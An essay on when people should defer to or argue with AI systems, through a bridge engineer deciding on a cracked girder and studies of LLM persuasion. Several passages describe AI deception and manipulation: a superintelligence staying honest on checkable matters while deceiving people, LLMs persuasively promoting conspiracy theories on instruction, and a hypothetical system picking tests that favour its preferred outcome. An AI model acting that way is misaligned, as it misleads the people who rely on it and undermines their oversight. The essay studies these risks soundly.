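This reply protects Ann's convictions, but people could use it to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough. Elga says that Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, since his view is only about how much weight Beth's opinion deserves once Ann has heard the arguments and remains unconvinced. That is fair, but Ann's low opinion of Beth may affect how carefully she listens.

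The visitor that gives no weight to individual lives is an extreme version of Beth. The engineer can compare its measurements with her own and may find that it judges cracks as well as she does, or better. But when they disagree about whether six deaths matter, they also disagree about almost every question she could use to test its moral judgement. She has no neutral basis for calling it a peer, an inferior or a superior on that subject, so she can't use the equal weight view or the arithmetic to decide what to do.

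An LLM poses nearly the opposite problem. It learned from human writing, so it may share enough of the engineer's outlook for her to judge its reliability on moral questions. But this also makes it more likely to share her mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right.

### The taxi driver and the navigation app

Murcia Carbonell (2024), in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, asks whether an AI system that produces something like opinions can be an epistemic peer. The main example is Javier, an experienced taxi driver who compares his route to the airport with the one from Google Maps. Murcia Carbonell requires peers to know the same evidence, be equally good at evaluating it, and disclose all their evidence and arguments to each other.

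Murcia Carbonell accepts that Google Maps can meet the evidence condition. The app has far more data than Javier, but he could check the traffic online or phone another driver. It can also meet the evaluation condition if judged by its results. But it fails the disclosure condition, because nobody can trace how it weighed the evidence, and it neither understands its answer nor stands behind it. Murcia Carbonell concludes that the app is not a peer.

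The condition about evidence seems too easy to meet. If Javier has the app's evidence just because he could look it up, then almost everyone has the same evidence about almost everything. The app also lacks some of his evidence, such as the fact that his car overheats in the city centre.

The disclosure condition seems too demanding for peerhood in Elga's sense. Suppose Javier and the app have disagreed 200 times, and each has been right in 100 of them. When they next disagree, he should take the app's route seriously, even if he has no idea how the app chose it. Murcia Carbonell acknowledges that some philosophers require full disclosure only for a genuine disagreement, not for peerhood. The objections that the app doesn't understand or assert anything are about its standing, so they don't show that it is less likely than Javier to be right.

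Disclosure also matters because it lets one peer help correct the other. If Javier knew that the app had chosen a road because it looked empty, he could point out that the police had just closed the road. Without the app's reasons, he can only weigh its answer against his own.

### Doctors who disagree with software

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) doubt that medical AI can fit the concept of a peer, because qualities like intelligence and freedom from bias hardly apply to software. Their objection is a problem for Gutting's and Kelly's definitions of a peer, but much less of a problem for Elga's.

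Their example concerns a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system, with a record comparable to human doctors', recommends a full course of blood thinners, but Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. The system has compared the patient with many similar patients, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's worries about bleeding.

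Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that doctors should defer to the software or overrule it. They also criticise Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's proposal that a doctor must consult a second doctor whenever the AI disagrees. The requirement could delay urgent treatment, and it assumes that agreement between doctor and software needs no checking. If both are wrong, the software's agreement may make the doctor more confident in the mistake, an effect other researchers call "false confirmation".

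In the earlier figures, the doctor and the software are each right in 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the rule sends 32 cases to a second doctor and misses the 4 in which both are wrong. If they are both wrong in 12 cases, the rule sends only 16 for review and misses those 12. Overlapping errors therefore lead to fewer disagreements, which makes the rule look less necessary even though it misses more errors.

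Dr Parker might respond to the disagreement by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues regard this as a way to use the system's recommendation without simply obeying it. This compromise may be good medicine, but a middle course isn't always best. If the engineer thinks that the girder is about to fail and the system's forecast is that it will hold, closing one lane might cause delays without preventing a collapse.

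The two recommendations may also reflect different values. The software's gives more weight to the risk from the clot, and Dr Parker's gives more weight to the risk of bleeding. Even if both assigned the same probability to each outcome, they could still disagree about the treatment, so averaging their probabilities wouldn't help.

### Aumann's theorem

When two parties disagree about a probability because they have different evidence, each one's opinion is a clue to the evidence behind it. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under strong assumptions, they can't knowingly go on disagreeing. As Kelly explains, they must have the same prior probabilities, which are those they would assign without any evidence, and update them by Bayes' theorem. They must also have common knowledge of each other's current opinions, meaning that each knows both opinions, knows that the other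 knows them, and so on.

Suppose the crack has nine equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 9, and the bridge is dangerous only if the explanation is 3 or 4. From its sensors, the system learns whether the explanation is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. From her inspection, the engineer learns whether it is in the group 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9. Both know what all the groups are, but neither knows the other's result. The true explanation is 1. They take turns announcing only the probability that the bridge is dangerous.

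| Speaker | Explanations the speaker considers possible | Announced probability | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | It isn't 7, 8 or 9, or the system would have announced 0 |
| Engineer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | It isn't 5 or 6, or she would have announced 0 |
| System | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | It isn't 4, or the system would have announced 1 |
| Engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Nothing new |

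The system's second announcement is the same as its first, but it gives the engineer new information. If the explanation had been 4, the system would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities. Her announcement would have left only 4, and the system would have become certain of danger. Since it still says 1/3, she can rule out 4 and lower her own probability to 1/3. They now agree, although neither has described any evidence.

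Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that they have used all their evidence. Suppose instead that the bridge is dangerous only if exactly one of two bolts is loose, and each bolt has an independent 50% chance of being loose. The engineer has checked one bolt and the system the other. Whatever they found, each still puts the probability of danger at 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates. If they had told each other what they found, they would have known whether the bridge was dangerous.

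Kelly argues that the theorem doesn't apply to peers as he defines them, who have the same evidence and still disagree. People who share prior probabilities agree in advance about what any evidence would show, so if they also had the same evidence, they would already agree. The assumption of shared priors also excludes many deep disagreements. For example, a visitor that gives no weight to testimony doesn't start from the same probabilities as the engineer.

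### Agreement without perfect reasoners

Aumann's theorem leaves open how long agreement might take. Scott Aaronson proved a bound in 2005, which Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, restate. Two perfect Bayesian reasoners with a shared prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within ε of each other after a number of messages proportional to

1 / (ε²δ).

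For a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of each other, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the expression equals 1,000. Halving the permitted gap quadruples that number. The bound doesn't depend on how much evidence the parties have, so a system with ten years of readings needn't send them all. The bound is also a worst case, so the parties may agree much sooner, as they did in the example with nine explanations.

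Nobody is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and people rarely share a prior with software, so Collina and colleagues replace both assumptions with a condition called conversation calibration. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model consider a new case each day. They take turns stating a probability until they nearly agree, and then learn the outcome. If the model is calibrated, then across all the days when the doctor said 60% in one round and the model gave 40% in the next, the predicted event happened 40% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the doctor must meet a matching condition.

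If both do, then over enough days they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of those days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are on average more accurate than either's first predictions, and longer conversations improve accuracy more. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to.

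In another version, the doctor needn't state probabilities. Each party names the action it considers best, and they stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 if ε and δ are both 0.1 and the value of outcomes runs from 0 to 1. This would suit an engineer who finds it easier to say "ban lorries" than to put a number on the risk.

The method can correct the model's habits but can't make the human calibrated. It also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. The county could use it for routine decisions about potholes and worn joints, where the county soon learns who was right. For a single decision about a cracked girder, the guarantee again requires perfect Bayesian reasoning and a correct shared prior. Since the messages contain only probabilities or actions, the engineer and the system could agree to keep the bridge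 open without her learning how the forecast accounted for the rust.

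## Superior judgement: when to defer and when to argue

In the bridge case as first described, the system's past forecasts had been better than the engineer's. This suggests a simple case against arguing with it. If they disagree about the girder, the system is probably right. It has the records of thousands of similar bridges, so it has very likely allowed for whatever she would say. If she adjusts its forecast to fit her own opinion, she will usually make it worse, so she should adopt the forecast and set her own reasons aside.

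The argument for deferring depends on a substantial difference in ability. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) notes that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. On Jäger's fullest definition, an authority must also be able and prepared to help the other person reach the truth.

### Zagzebski's preemption thesis

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this kind of deference. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), she restates her preemption thesis that an authority's belief gives other people a reason to share it, and that this reason replaces their own reasons on the matter instead of being added to them.

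Zagzebski modelled her thesis on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In one of Raz's examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who should base her decision on the reasons that apply to them. Once she has decided, they can't keep acting on those reasons separately, because that would defeat the purpose of consulting her. Raz thought that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief. She argued that a person should accept an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself.

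The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Suppose, as in the earlier table, that the system is right 95% of the time and the engineer 80%, so that in 100 cases it is right in 19 of their 23 disagreements. She will be right 95 times if she always follows it, but only about 87 times if she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements. Compromise has a similar drawback. Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* describes an authority who is 78% confident of a claim. Anyone who also weighs their own contrary reasons will end up less confident, although the authority's figure was probably better.

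These figures apply when the engineer can't tell which disagreements she will win. Suppose she overruled the system only five times, when she had some special reason to, and was right in three of the five. She would then be right 96 times in all, more than the system alone. So the track-record argument shows that routinely overruling a superior leads to more mistakes, but not that a superior's opinion should always replace one's own reasons.

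Arnon Keren accepts preemption but criticises this defence of it. An investor following a financial expert must either sell the shares or keep them, but a believer can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so the follower still does best by copying the authority. She grants that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

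### Reasons the authority hasn't considered

When the philosopher Joseph Bocheński was training as a pilot, his instructor told him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński chose a height of 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, said "Nonsense!", told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. Jäger uses the story to ask why a learner should assume that an authority has considered all the learner's reasons. The instructor had shown no interest in Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

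Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann agree that she should use her own observation, but say that the astronomer is no longer an authority on the question, because she now has a method of answering it that is at least as good. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose his authority if she looked up and did see the comet, which is absurd. The defence also concedes that a layperson's own observation can end an expert's authority on a question, so the engineer who has touched the crack may be able to do the same for several questions about the girder.

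An inspector should add her own reasons to a system's forecast only if the forecast doesn't already include them. Suppose the system puts the chance of a collapse this month at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and she sees fresh rust on a girder. Such rust is three times as common on girders that are about to fail as on girders that will hold, and it gives her information that the gauges don't. If the system didn't know about the rust, she should raise the odds to 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. If it did, she should stay at 1%, because otherwise she would count the rust twice. Preemption, which replaces her reasons with the authority's, gives the right answer only in the second case. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (Lackey, 2016) rejects both the policy of always adding one's reasons to the authority's and the policy of always replacing them.

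### Gross error and bad authorities

A person who has put all her own reasons aside may have no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who has always given sensible advice and then prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks laypeople can make such judgements without using their own views on the disputed question. They can check whether other authorities disagree, whether the supposed authority has made logical mistakes, and whether the claim has consequences that another field has shown to be false.

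These checks would rule out the pills, but not every bad authority. Jennifer Lackey points out that someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously choose them as authorities, and preemption would then protect the beliefs she most needs to question. Jäger answers that such people aren't authorities, since they aren't better placed to know the truth. This preserves the definition of an authority but doesn't help anyone who has chosen badly. Lackey has also written about "predatory experts" such as Larry Nassar, the American gymnastics doctor who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. A patient's sense that something is wrong may be the best evidence she has, and under preemption she would give it no weight.

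### Lange's total-evidence view

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the objections to preemption apply with more force to AI systems than to people. Because a system is so often right, users may assume that it has considered everything they know, even information nobody gave it. People can often notice when a human expert hesitates or is inconsistent, but Lange thinks AI systems give few such signs. The systems may also select what users see, so that users never see evidence of a mistake. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasoning to support it.

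The last point applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to an LLM, which can give reasons on request. But an LLM's stated reasons may differ from what led to its answer, so the doctor could feel well informed and still be deferring blindly.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. The user should normally defer, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

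- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This procedure is closer to preemption than it sounds. When none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers, and her own reasons don't affect what she believes. Zagzebski could also accept the first two exceptions, since nobody should conscientiously trust a system on questions where it does badly. The main disagreement is about the fourth, which is also the easiest to abuse, because almost anyone who disagrees with an expert can think of something the expert may have overlooked. If the engineer used this exception every time, she would again be right only 80% of the time.

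Lange suggests that a user with a new reason can either weigh it against the system's conclusion herself or give it to the system and ask for a new assessment. When the system is the superior judge, asking for a new assessment is usually better, because the user may not know how much her reason matters. For example, an engineer may know about rust without knowing how significant it is. Asking also makes deference a conversation, since the user supplies a reason and the system has to respond.

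According to Lange, the total-evidence view gives people a reason to keep practising their skills and supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as morality. Lange also thinks few current systems meet the conditions for justified deference, though some thoroughly tested medical imaging systems come close.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

An authority on a subject is usually defined as someone who knows or understands more about it than others do, which excludes any system that has no beliefs. In 2025 Rico Hauswald proposed changing the definition. Mizrahi (2025) quotes him in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* as saying that deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the belief they suggest. Part of Hauswald's argument is that people already defer to things without beliefs. Zagzebski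 likewise accepts that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative, though she agrees with her critic Benjamin McMyler that trust between people creates a stronger kind of authority.

Mizrahi argues against Hauswald that LLMs are "bullshit machines", which generate text without concern for whether it is true, so their outputs don't deserve the respect due to an authority. Mizrahi also argues that LLMs can't take responsibility for what they say. Hauswald replied in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, 2026). The question is a good one, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either. Deference should depend on whether something ties the outputs to the facts, and people can find that out for a forecasting system by checking its forecasts.

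Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They would call a person and a system together an expert, if the person has learned to use the system well. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI alone only a weak authority in some contexts. Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and human experts against a 2026 critique by Boisseau. They say the comparison was only ever meant to show that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

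Much of this dispute is about which features of a human expert are worth having a word for. If the system's forecasts are reliable, the engineer should move her own estimate towards them, whether or not the system understands steel. But reliability won't be enough if the council later wants somebody to answer for the decision. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. This is plausible for an action such as closing a public road, but it seems too strong for belief. A falling barometer with an excellent record would still be a reason to expect rain even if nobody answered for it.

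Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes leaving the definitions alone and treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever the similarities matter. This raises the familiar question of how to choose between two of them.

### Goldman's problem of the novice and two experts

Suppose a second system, from another company, forecasts that the girder will fail within a week. The engineer now has to decide which system to defer to, so a rule of deferring is not enough. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice can't judge the experts' claims directly, but Goldman listed five sources of evidence she might use.

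| Source of evidence | Use with human experts | Difficulty with non-human experts |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may answer objections better | A system can produce fluent answers whether or not it is right |
| Agreement of other experts | More independent experts may take one side | Copies and similar models share mistakes |
| Appraisals by others, including credentials | Degrees, licences and reputation | Passing a test shows less about skills outside the test |
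| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert, and who gains | The developer's interests or an alien's aims may be hidden |
| Past record | How often each has been right | Old results may not apply to a new version or a rare event |

Goldman doubted whether agreement among experts counts for much when they aren't independent. A guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever he says is no more credible than a guru with one, and a model is no more credible because its copies agree with it.

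Credentials are much less useful for judging a system than a person, because a system's skills don't always go together in familiar ways. A system might answer every question on a bridge engineer's exam correctly and still fail to notice a loose gauge, so a county would have to test it on the work itself. An extraterrestrial might have excellent qualifications from home, but an engineer would need to know what they certified.

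The past record remains the best evidence. Goldman observed that a novice who can't follow astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. The engineer can compare the two systems' old forecasts with what happened to the bridges, without knowing how either system works or whether it has beliefs. But a record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one in every 33 bridges that a system calls safe for a month falls within that month. The system would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making 100 such forecasts without a collapse. A county that wanted assurance about risks of one in a thousand would need thousands of cases, or a way to test the parts of the forecast separately.

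*Facing AI* (2023) is more pessimistic and holds that laypeople lack reliable indicators for identifying the relevant AI experts. This is probably true of someone using a chatbot for the first time, but less true of an organisation that keeps records, such as a county with ten years of forecasts.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a principle of epistemic deference for humanity as a whole in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as the view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Bostrom used the principle in discussing which values to give such a machine. He thought its designers should leave some of the work of identifying those values to the machine, because their own moral views were probably mistaken in ways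 they couldn't see.

The principle is about what a superintelligence believes, but people would have only what it told them. A being that knew far more than any human would also be far better at deceiving people, so greater intelligence makes its beliefs more reliable but not necessarily its statements. An adviser that pursues other ends fails Raz's condition, however much it knows, because it doesn't help people act on their own reasons. Under Jäger's definition, an adviser that isn't prepared to help people find the truth isn't an authority for them. "Whenever feasible" therefore has to include having good grounds to think that the superintelligence is honest. Its past record might not provide those grounds, because it could tell the truth for years about everything people could check.

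### What argument is for when deference is rational

Even if the engineer has good grounds to trust the system and its forecasts really are better than hers, she may still want to know why the girder will hold. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know this, but denies that she understands why it is true. To understand why, she would have to be able to explain the reasons in her own words, draw the conclusion from them herself, and do the same in similar cases.

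Hills was writing about morality, but the engineer has a similar need. If she only adopts the forecast, she can't explain it to the council or use it to judge the next cracked girder. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who improve other people's understanding by helping them see how good their reasons are. When a pupil gets an answer wrong, a good teacher wants the pupil to find the mistake in the reasoning rather than just copy the right answer. To do that, the pupil first has to produce some reasoning.

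Hills thinks understanding matters more in morality than having the right belief, because people should act for the right reasons and be able to justify themselves to others. Zagzebski agrees that testimony can't provide moral understanding, but thinks accepting a moral belief on authority is justified in the same way as accepting any other belief on authority. In *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, Kallestrup and Cavasin discuss Ernest Sosa's related view that people defer on practical questions but seek first-hand insight into questions of value, a division they find too simple. Zagzebski has a point when the alternative to deferring is a serious wrong, since a man who knows that he is prejudiced should sometimes trust a fairer friend over his own judgement. But he has to be able to tell that the friend is fairer. The engineer can't tell whether a visitor that gives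 no weight to individual lives is a better judge of their value than she is, so she has no basis for deferring to it on that question.

Disagreement also exposes mistakes. In the earlier figures, the system is wrong in five cases out of 100, and the engineer disagrees with it in four of those. If she defers silently, nobody looks at those four cases again. If she objects whenever she disagrees, there will be 23 discussions, at most four of which can reveal an error by the system. Having 23 discussions may be too many for potholes but is very few for bridges. She can object only if she keeps forming her own opinions, and Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose that skill.

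Finally, the weaker party may have facts that nobody else has. In one of Popowicz's examples, a layperson who asks the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles has nothing useful to tell him. But a patient can tell her doctor what her symptoms feel like and whether she would accept a shorter life for a more comfortable one. Like the patient, the engineer at the bridge has such facts when she describes the rust.

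### The rust and the closure order

Suppose a collapse would kill about six people, and the ambulance service estimates that the longer route would cause one death a year, or about 0.08 a month. If the chance of a collapse this month is 1%, keeping the bridge open would cause an average of 0.06 deaths, slightly fewer than closing it. If the rust raises the chance to 2.9%, that average rises to about 0.18, and closing the bridge is clearly better. The decision can therefore depend on one thing she saw, even though the system may be a far better judge of girders than she is.

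She should therefore tell the system about the rust before deciding whether to defer. If it replies that inspectors scraped the paint off last week, the rust means little and she can accept the 1% forecast. If it didn't know about the rust, she should ask for a new forecast, since the system is probably also better than she is at judging how much the rust matters. She doesn't need to win the argument in either case, but she does have to decide for herself whether comparing average deaths is the right way to choose, or whether the county owes something more to drivers who trust it to close an unsafe bridge.

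If she can't find out by evening whether the forecast already includes the rust, she has to allow for both possibilities. Over the month, an unnecessary closure would cause an average of about 0.02 deaths, and wrongly leaving the bridge open would cause about 0.09. On these figures, she should close it unless she is at least 80% sure that the forecast already includes the rust.

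## What a convincing argument shows when the arguer is stronger

Suppose the engineer asks whether the forecast allows for the rust, and the system sends back four pages that explain how bare steel weathers, compare the crack with eleven similar ones, and answer objections she hasn't raised. She can't find a mistake in them. If a colleague had written the pages, she would probably take this as a sign that the forecast was right. But the system might be able to defend a wrong forecast equally well, in which case her failure to find a mistake is very weak evidence that this one is right.

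### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander described this problem in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, an author of pseudohistory, and thought him so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and found them devastating. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who had equally impressive evidence for theories that couldn't all be true. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit.

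Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believed. If somebody offers him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was quite different from what they describe, he will agree that it makes sense and not change his mind at all. He calls this policy "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychological term for animals and people who stop trying once they learn that their efforts make no difference.

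He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks less educated people are right to apply it more widely, because otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could argue them into anything.

Someone who follows this policy can still defer to others. Alexander still believes the archaeologists because of their position in the field rather than their skill in debate. The engineer could likewise rely on the system's forecasting record while giving no weight to how well it defends this particular forecast.

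### How far an arguer's success should move you

Alexander says that ignoring such arguments is the correct Bayesian response. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that the arguer convinces you, in the sense that you find the case compelling and can't fault it. Your odds should change as follows:

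new odds = old odds × (chance of convincing you if right) / (chance of convincing you if wrong).

Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary arguer convinces you 90% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong, so being convinced should multiply your odds by 3, raising them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A very strong arguer convinces you 99% of the time when right and 97% of the time when wrong, so being convinced should multiply your odds by only about 1.02, which leaves you at about 20%. The table gives the average results for 100 claims of this kind, 20 of them true.

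| Arguer | True claims you find convincing | False claims you find convincing | Chance the claim is true if the arguer convinces you | Chance it is true if the arguer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 43% | 3% |
| Very strong | 19.8 of 20 | 77.6 of 80 | 20% | 8% |

Even when the ordinary arguer convinces people, you should think the claim is more likely false than true. Its probability is then 43%, though that would be ample reason to close a bridge if the claim were that a girder is about to fail. The very strong arguer's failures are more informative than its successes, but it fails fewer than three times in 100.

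How much a convincing argument shows depends on whether the arguer's skill helps false claims as much as true ones. A strong arguer who convinced you 99% of the time when right and 1% of the time when wrong would be an excellent adviser, while a weak one whose rates were 40% and 38% would be nearly useless.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions with two possible answers. For each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, assigned at random. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, people chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time if that answer was right and 45.7% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. For human persuaders, who earned money by succeeding, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of about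 2.4. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but its success was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

These ratios also reflect what people already knew. Those who took the quiz alone chose the right answer about 70% of the time, or about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. So people's final answers were slightly less reliable after an argument with Claude than without one. But after people had seen through one of Claude's attempts to mislead them, they accepted its answers 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%.

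Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed a model to argue either for the theory or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. The difference in size was not statistically significant, even though a fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. Large changes of opinion were more common among people who had heard the case against a theory, so the truth had some advantage.

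The truth gained a much larger advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. Sometimes it began presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracies, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and were very persuasive. How much an arguer's success counts as evidence therefore depends on what the arguer is willing to defend as well as on its skill. Computer scientists have proposed ways to make false claims harder to defend.

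### Being unable to answer an argument

In a LessWrong discussion of Alexander's essay *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one reader replied that understanding an argument is very different from being unable to counter it. This reader can't help believing a valid argument once they understand it, but thinks that accepting whatever one can't answer invites manipulation. The reader also expects to be able to defeat false arguments from much smarter people by asking good questions, as long as those people can't fabricate evidence.

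This is a good reply, and it fits the arithmetic, because people are less likely to accept a false argument if they understand it. A pupil who has followed every step of the proof that there is no largest prime needn't worry about how clever her teacher is, but his cleverness matters a great deal if she has only failed to think of an objection. However, people can be wrong about whether they have understood. Alexander presumably felt that he understood Velikovsky, and mathematicians accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

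Another reader, satt, observes that people who hold standard views have seldom studied the evidence for them. satt believes in plate tectonics without having looked up the arguments, whereas someone who thinks the earth is shrinking has probably looked them up to attack them. satt would therefore expect to lose a debate with that person, even though plate tectonics is true. A third reader, TimS, objects that Alexander is only describing his own ignorance of a topic, and that people can learn to recognise good arguments. That may be so, but Alexander did not want to spend thirty years learning Near Eastern history to judge Velikovsky for himself.

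The engineer knows a lot about steel, so she can judge the parts of the system's four-page argument separately instead of accepting or ignoring all of it. She can follow the explanation of how bare steel weathers, and she can call the inspectors to ask whether they scraped off the paint. She may not be able to assess the comparison with eleven other cracks, because she doesn't know how the system chose them, so she should give little weight to how convincing that comparison sounds.

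Alexander acknowledges that refusing to listen at all has a drawback. He thinks people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that some basic belief is wrong and get others to consider it. A person who refuses to listen keeps whatever they believed first, and Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to claim that astrology doesn't work.

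Suppose the 100 claims in the table were warnings about girders. An engineer who ignored every argument would miss all 20 real dangers. The ordinary arguer would have drawn her attention to 18 of them, along with 24 false alarms. If the warnings came from the very strong arguer, she would lose almost nothing by ignoring how convincing they were, but if she ignored the arguments entirely, she would still miss any facts in them that she could check.

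### The prosecutor and the judge

An arguer who controls which evidence exists can gain a great deal without saying anything false. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge is perfectly rational, wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to summon and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly.

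With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation, designed as follows.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants (30) | Innocent defendants (70) | Chance of guilt, given this result |
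|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% |

When the result points to guilt, conviction and acquittal are equally good choices for the judge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the investigation very slightly more accurate, and she would.) She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this outcome.

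The investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3, just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge hasn't made any mistake about the probabilities, but the investigation hasn't helped her either. She would have decided 70 cases in 100 correctly by acquitting everybody. She still gets 70 right, but her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

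A stricter standard of proof would protect the defendants. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure, the prosecutor could win at most about 33 convictions in 100 cases, because at least nine in ten of those convicted would have to be guilty.

A bridge system that favoured keeping roads open could use the same method. It might choose a test that nearly always passes sound girders but also quite often passes unsound ones, and then report every result to the engineer in full. Before relying on a test, she therefore needs to know who chose it and how often it passes girders that later fail.

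The economist Karthik Tadepalli asked on LessWrong whether this model could help people learn from persuasive AI (Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*). Eric Neyman replied that designers choose what an AI is rewarded for, so they can penalise it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. His reply is more reassuring for designers than for the engineer, who has to use a system somebody else designed.

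### Persuasion and manipulation

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). On this definition, the prosecutor persuades the judge, because she knows exactly how he designed the investigation. If he hid the design, he would be manipulating her, even if every result he reported was genuine.

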